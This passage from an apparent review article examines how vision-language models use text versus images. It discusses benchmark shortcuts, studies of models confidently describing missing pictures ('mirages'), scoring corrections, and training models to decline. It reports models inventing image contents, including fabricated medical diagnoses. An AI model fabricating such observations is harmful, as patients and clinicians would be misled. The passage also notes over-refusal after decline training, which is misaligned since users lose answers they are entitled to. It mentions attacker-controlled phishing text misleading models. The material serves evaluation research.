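The formula explains why a model follows the text, but not whether it should, because e_T measures how much a passage influences the model rather than how much influence the passage warrants. A model that accepted every clear statement as true would have a high e_T. The formula would then treat this over-reliance on text as strong evidence, even with equal weights on both sources.

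In some of the tests, following the wrong source is clearly an error. If the question asks what the caption says, the picture is irrelevant, and vice versa. The pizza question is almost as clear, because it asks about the pizza in the picture and the prompt warns that the text may be wrong. On a phishing site, the attacker controls the text, so a check that relies on it can miss the attack.

Barua and colleagues deliberately treated neither answer as correct. One of their documents shows the invoice number 100001, while the passage gives 52479. A person with a sharp scan would probably trust it over the passage. If the scan were too blurred to read, it would be sensible to use the number in the passage, and a model that did so would not be taking a shortcut. The models' general shift towards the more legible source is therefore reasonable, at least in direction.

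But a text can be easy to read and still be unreliable. Random words make a passage harder to read and also suggest that something is wrong with it, while a fluent lie has no such visible flaw. The misleading sentences in Deng and colleagues' test were fluent, and most of the models lost accuracy even after a warning. A stricter test would keep both sources clear and tell the model how often each had been right in the past. A model that weighs sources well should then rely less on a caption writer who is usually wrong.

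If a model changes its answer when the same passage is presented as an image, or when the picture and text swap places, that is a fault whichever answer is correct, because neither change affects which source is true. Lee and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence of this fault, and they include much newer models than those in the original work on blind faith in text.

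## Answering questions about a picture that is missing

Researchers can test how much a vision-language model needs a picture by asking the question without it. As in other partial-input tests, a model that still answers correctly may have used a shortcut, prior knowledge or memory of the benchmark.

### Common answers in the first datasets

The first large dataset for visual question answering, VQA (2015), has 614,000 questions about photographs. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that many of these questions had predictable answers. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of questions starting with "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those starting with "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions starting with "Do you see a" scored 87%. The people who wrote the questions could see the pictures, so they mostly asked about a clock tower when the picture showed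 one.

*Yin and Yang* (2015) removed this cue from yes/no questions about clipart scenes. Each question came with two scenes, one where the answer was yes and one where it was no, and a model given only the question then did no better than chance. Goyal and colleagues couldn't edit photographs that way, so they searched for suitable ones. Workers looked at 24 photographs similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. They found none for 22% of questions, partly because some answers rarely vary, such as the color of a banana.

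Models trained on the original data were less accurate on the paired questions. A model that saw only the question fell from 48.2% to 41.4%, and the best model with pictures fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. The advantage from seeing the picture was about 12 points on the original questions and 13 on the paired ones, so the points the best model lost had probably come from language. Training on a balanced set of the original size widened the advantage to nearly 15 points. Another model still gave the same answer to both pictures in 49% of pairs after balanced training, down from 60% after ordinary training.

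### Descriptions of pictures that don't exist

Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones can also answer without the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent questions about missing pictures to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They use "mirage" for a response that describes a picture the model never received, without expressing any doubt. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, and the models produced mirages in over 60% of cases on average. When asked what tissue a missing slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro said there were exactly 98 people in a missing picture of a crowd.

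The rate depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most had rates of 90–100%. The models detected the missing picture more often in their consumer apps than through their programming interfaces, but a line stating that there was one attachment largely removed this difference.

The scoring defines "mirage" rather broadly. GPT-5 checked each response for any mention of a missing image or any uncertainty, and everything else counted as a mirage. A confident answer in general terms would therefore count even if it described nothing.

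OpenAI reported a very different result when it released GPT-5 in 2025. With the images removed from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, but GPT-5 did so only 9% of the time. OpenAI was testing its own models, and only on charts, but the difference between them suggests that combining text and images doesn't inevitably produce mirages.

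Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, in a prompt that said one image was attached when none was. This is roughly what might happen if an upload failed and the software didn't detect it. The mirages described illnesses clearly more often than normal findings, and some of those illnesses, such as melanoma and a type of heart attack, call for urgent action.

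### What the mirage score measures

Asadi and colleagues next tested four models on six benchmarks, with and without the pictures. Their mirage score for a model on a benchmark is

mirage score = 100 × accuracy without pictures / accuracy with pictures

Each model averaged about 70–80% across the six benchmarks. The prompts named the benchmark and, on the multiple-choice tests, told the model it must select an answer. A correct choice under those conditions is evidence that the text helped, but not that the model treated a picture as present.

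The mirage score also doesn't correct for guessing. On questions with four options, a model that scores 60% without pictures and 80% with them has a mirage score of 60 / 80, or 75%. Its retention, the share of above-chance accuracy that remains without pictures, is (60 − 25) / (80 − 25), or about 64%. If the same model guessed at random without pictures, its retention would be zero, but its mirage score would be about 31%.

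The correction matters most for yes/no questions. Asadi and colleagues emphasise that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without pictures was larger than the gain from adding them. But VQA-RAD, their radiology benchmark, consists of 430 yes/no questions, so random guessing would score about 50%, and pictures could then add at most 50 points. A model that guessed at random without pictures would therefore show the same pattern unless it answered every question correctly with them.

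The paper gives enough figures to calculate retention for three benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro (university subjects). Guessing would score 20% on the first two and 25% on the third. All figures below are percentages.

| Benchmark | Model | With pictures | Without | Mirage score | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
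| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |

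Average retention is 47%, compared with an average mirage score of 63%. Retention of 47% is still high for questions that are supposed to need a picture, especially on MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer.

The Gemini 3 Pro results don't fit the paper's main claim. Pictures more than doubled the model's score on both MicroVQA (from 32.1 to 68.8) and MedXpertQA-MM. To average 70% over all six benchmarks, its mirage score would have to be about 90% on the other three. The figures without pictures come from the paper's account of its cleaning method, so they may be from a separate run, or one set of figures may contain a mistake.

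### Telling a model to guess

GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks in the table above when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and its reason. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with the original prompt in 23 subjects, higher with the guessing prompt in five, and tied in two. If the prompts were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in a thousand trials.

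The researchers suggest that the model reasons cautiously from obvious clues in the text when told to guess, but that when it behaves as though a picture exists, it constructs one and so draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it wouldn't otherwise use.

The difference in accuracy is probably real, but there are simpler explanations. The word "guess" may make the model reason less before it answers. The new prompt contradicts itself by still telling the model to answer from the provided image. And if the model sometimes replied that it couldn't tell, those replies would count as errors even if it could have guessed the answer. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling the model that the picture is missing but asking for the most probable answer after careful thought. They would also need to report how often the model declined to answer, and to test more than one model.

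Benchmark makers often look for questions that don't need a picture by withholding the picture and asking a model to guess. This check will miss some questions that the model can answer without the picture under an ordinary prompt.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model that can't process images, on 100,000 of the training questions and their answers. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes hard to tell from the reference ones. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training is unlikely to have included the questions.

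Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, took this as a sign that something is "deeply wrong". That is a fair criticism of the benchmark, because a score that a model can reach without any X-rays is poor evidence of skill at reading them. But the result is weak evidence about the frontier models. The small model had learned from 100,000 questions made in the same way as the test, while the radiologists had presumably had no such practice. The small model's score, like those of the classifiers that saw only hypotheses, shows that the dataset contains cues, but not whether other models use them.

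### What B-Clean removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for comparing models on an existing benchmark:

1. Test every candidate model on the whole benchmark without pictures.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed questions, then also remove whatever it can answer.
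4. Test all the candidates with pictures on the remaining questions.

The researchers skipped the third step and used three models. The arrows show each model's percentage accuracy with pictures before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
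| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

B-Clean removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, but many of those questions may have needed their pictures. A model that gets no help from the text still guesses right a quarter of the time on four options. If three models guess independently, the chance that all three miss a question and it survives is 0.75³, or 42%. On that assumption, about 1,010 MMMU-Pro questions needed their pictures, of which 428 survived, and nearly 600 of the 1,302 removals were due to lucky guesses. The true number of lucky removals is probably lower, because models tend to make the same guesses. But the problem grows with the number of models, and ten random guessers would leave under 6% of a benchmark in which every question needed its picture.

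The surviving questions are also an unusual selection, since every model got them wrong without the picture. A model that ignored the picture and repeated its earlier answer would score zero on them. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often kept a wrong answer the text had led it to. Some of the questions may also be very hard or have errors in their answer keys.

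The models did much better on MMMU-Pro. They answered 67–73% of the questions that none of them had got right without pictures, far more than luck could explain, so they clearly used the pictures on this benchmark. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use pictures, and they present B-Clean scores only as a way to compare the models that took part in the cleaning. Even that comparison is less precise than it looks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two benchmarks, but the gaps after cleaning were only 2.0 and 1.1 points, which could be chance.

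An earlier method, from *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025), scores a multiple-choice question by the probability that a text-only model gives the correct option, which makes it less sensitive to lucky guesses. On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about indoor videos, the paper's hand-written filters removed 54% of the questions. This raised one fine-tuned model's advantage from seeing the videos from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing as many questions at random left it at 12.4.

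### Knowledge, patterns and answer options

Brown and colleagues also tried to find out where correct answers without pictures come from. They fine-tuned a text-only model on four-fifths of a benchmark's test questions and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every question had a score. They compared the result with the same model's score before fine-tuning. Any gain must come from patterns in the benchmark's text.

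The gain was 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench. Over half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2", much as in the VQA dataset a decade earlier. In CV-Bench, one task is to pick the closer of two objects, and books are the right answer in 60 of 64 questions. Both benchmarks build their questions from templates. On MMMU, the forerunner of MMMU-Pro, the model gained nothing by the same measure, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the pictures. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from earlier training. That knowledge could include memory of the test questions, which their method doesn't separate from general knowledge.

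Medical questions give a similar result. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from questions based on two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions. Many of these questions describe the patient, so some of the remaining correct answers may come from sound medical reasoning.

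The researchers therefore chose 175 questions that clinicians agreed needed the image, many of which were little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% with images and 37.7% without, compared with 20% for guessing. Its retention was 38%, lower than most of the figures in the first table. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it usually refused to answer. A leaderboard would rank refusal last, although it is the better response when a doctor has forgotten to attach a scan.

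GPT-5 seems to have got its clues from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with ones from other questions, its accuracy without images fell to 20%, exactly chance. With images, its accuracy rose to 90.9%, because the new options were easy to rule out. The original options may have formed a pattern, such as several diseases that resemble the correct one. GPT-5 may also have seen the test items before and recognized them by their options, which may be all that identifies an item when the question is just "What is the diagnosis?"

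Another experiment tested whether models use the image when they have it. For 40 questions, the researchers replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers attributed the drop to reliance on learned associations, though the new images may also have been harder. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have used the new image in about half the cases.

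### Imagined pictures inside a model

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model could answer a question about a missing picture. It might work from the text alone, or it might form an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answer from that. Removing cues from a benchmark's text won't prevent the second.

Their evidence comes from two open models that did receive the pictures. The researchers called a response mirage-like if, without the picture, the model gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if it said it needed a picture. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activations told the two kinds apart with 72–75% accuracy on VQA-RAD, compared with 59–62% for a classifier using only the response's words.

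Another classifier reached 96–97% using the difference between a model's activations with and without the picture. That figure is less impressive because the labels already depend on how similar the two responses are, and similar responses should produce similar activations. The evidence for imagined pictures comes mainly from differences between benchmarks. Mirage-like responses were easiest to detect on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain few clues. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and haven't intervened in the models to test it.

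### Teaching a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, look for the cause in training. Compare the best possible model that ignores pictures with the best possible model that uses them. The difference in their average training loss is

loss without pictures − loss with pictures = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the picture V adds about the answer A once the model has the question Q. Suppose the picture always determines the answer. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, using the picture saves one bit per question. If 87% of the answers are "yes", as they are for questions that begin "Do you see a", it saves only 0.56 bits. Predictable answers therefore weaken, but don't remove, the incentive to use the picture.

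The second part of the explanation applies even to a model that uses pictures well. Ordinary training examples always include the right picture, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model would do without one. As a result, training doesn't teach the model to point out that a picture is missing.

Ahmed and colleagues added such examples. They paired each training question with its own picture, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind, and trained the model to decline in the last three cases. Before this, they trained part of the model to match questions with the right pictures. Across 15 versions of ten models, the mirage rate on blank and wrong pictures fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong picture of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. General training in refusing didn't have this effect, so the improvement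 seems to come from the blank and wrong pictures.

The trained models also declined some questions that came with the right picture. One model, trained four times with different random seeds, declined 3.5% of these questions in its best run and 25% in its worst.
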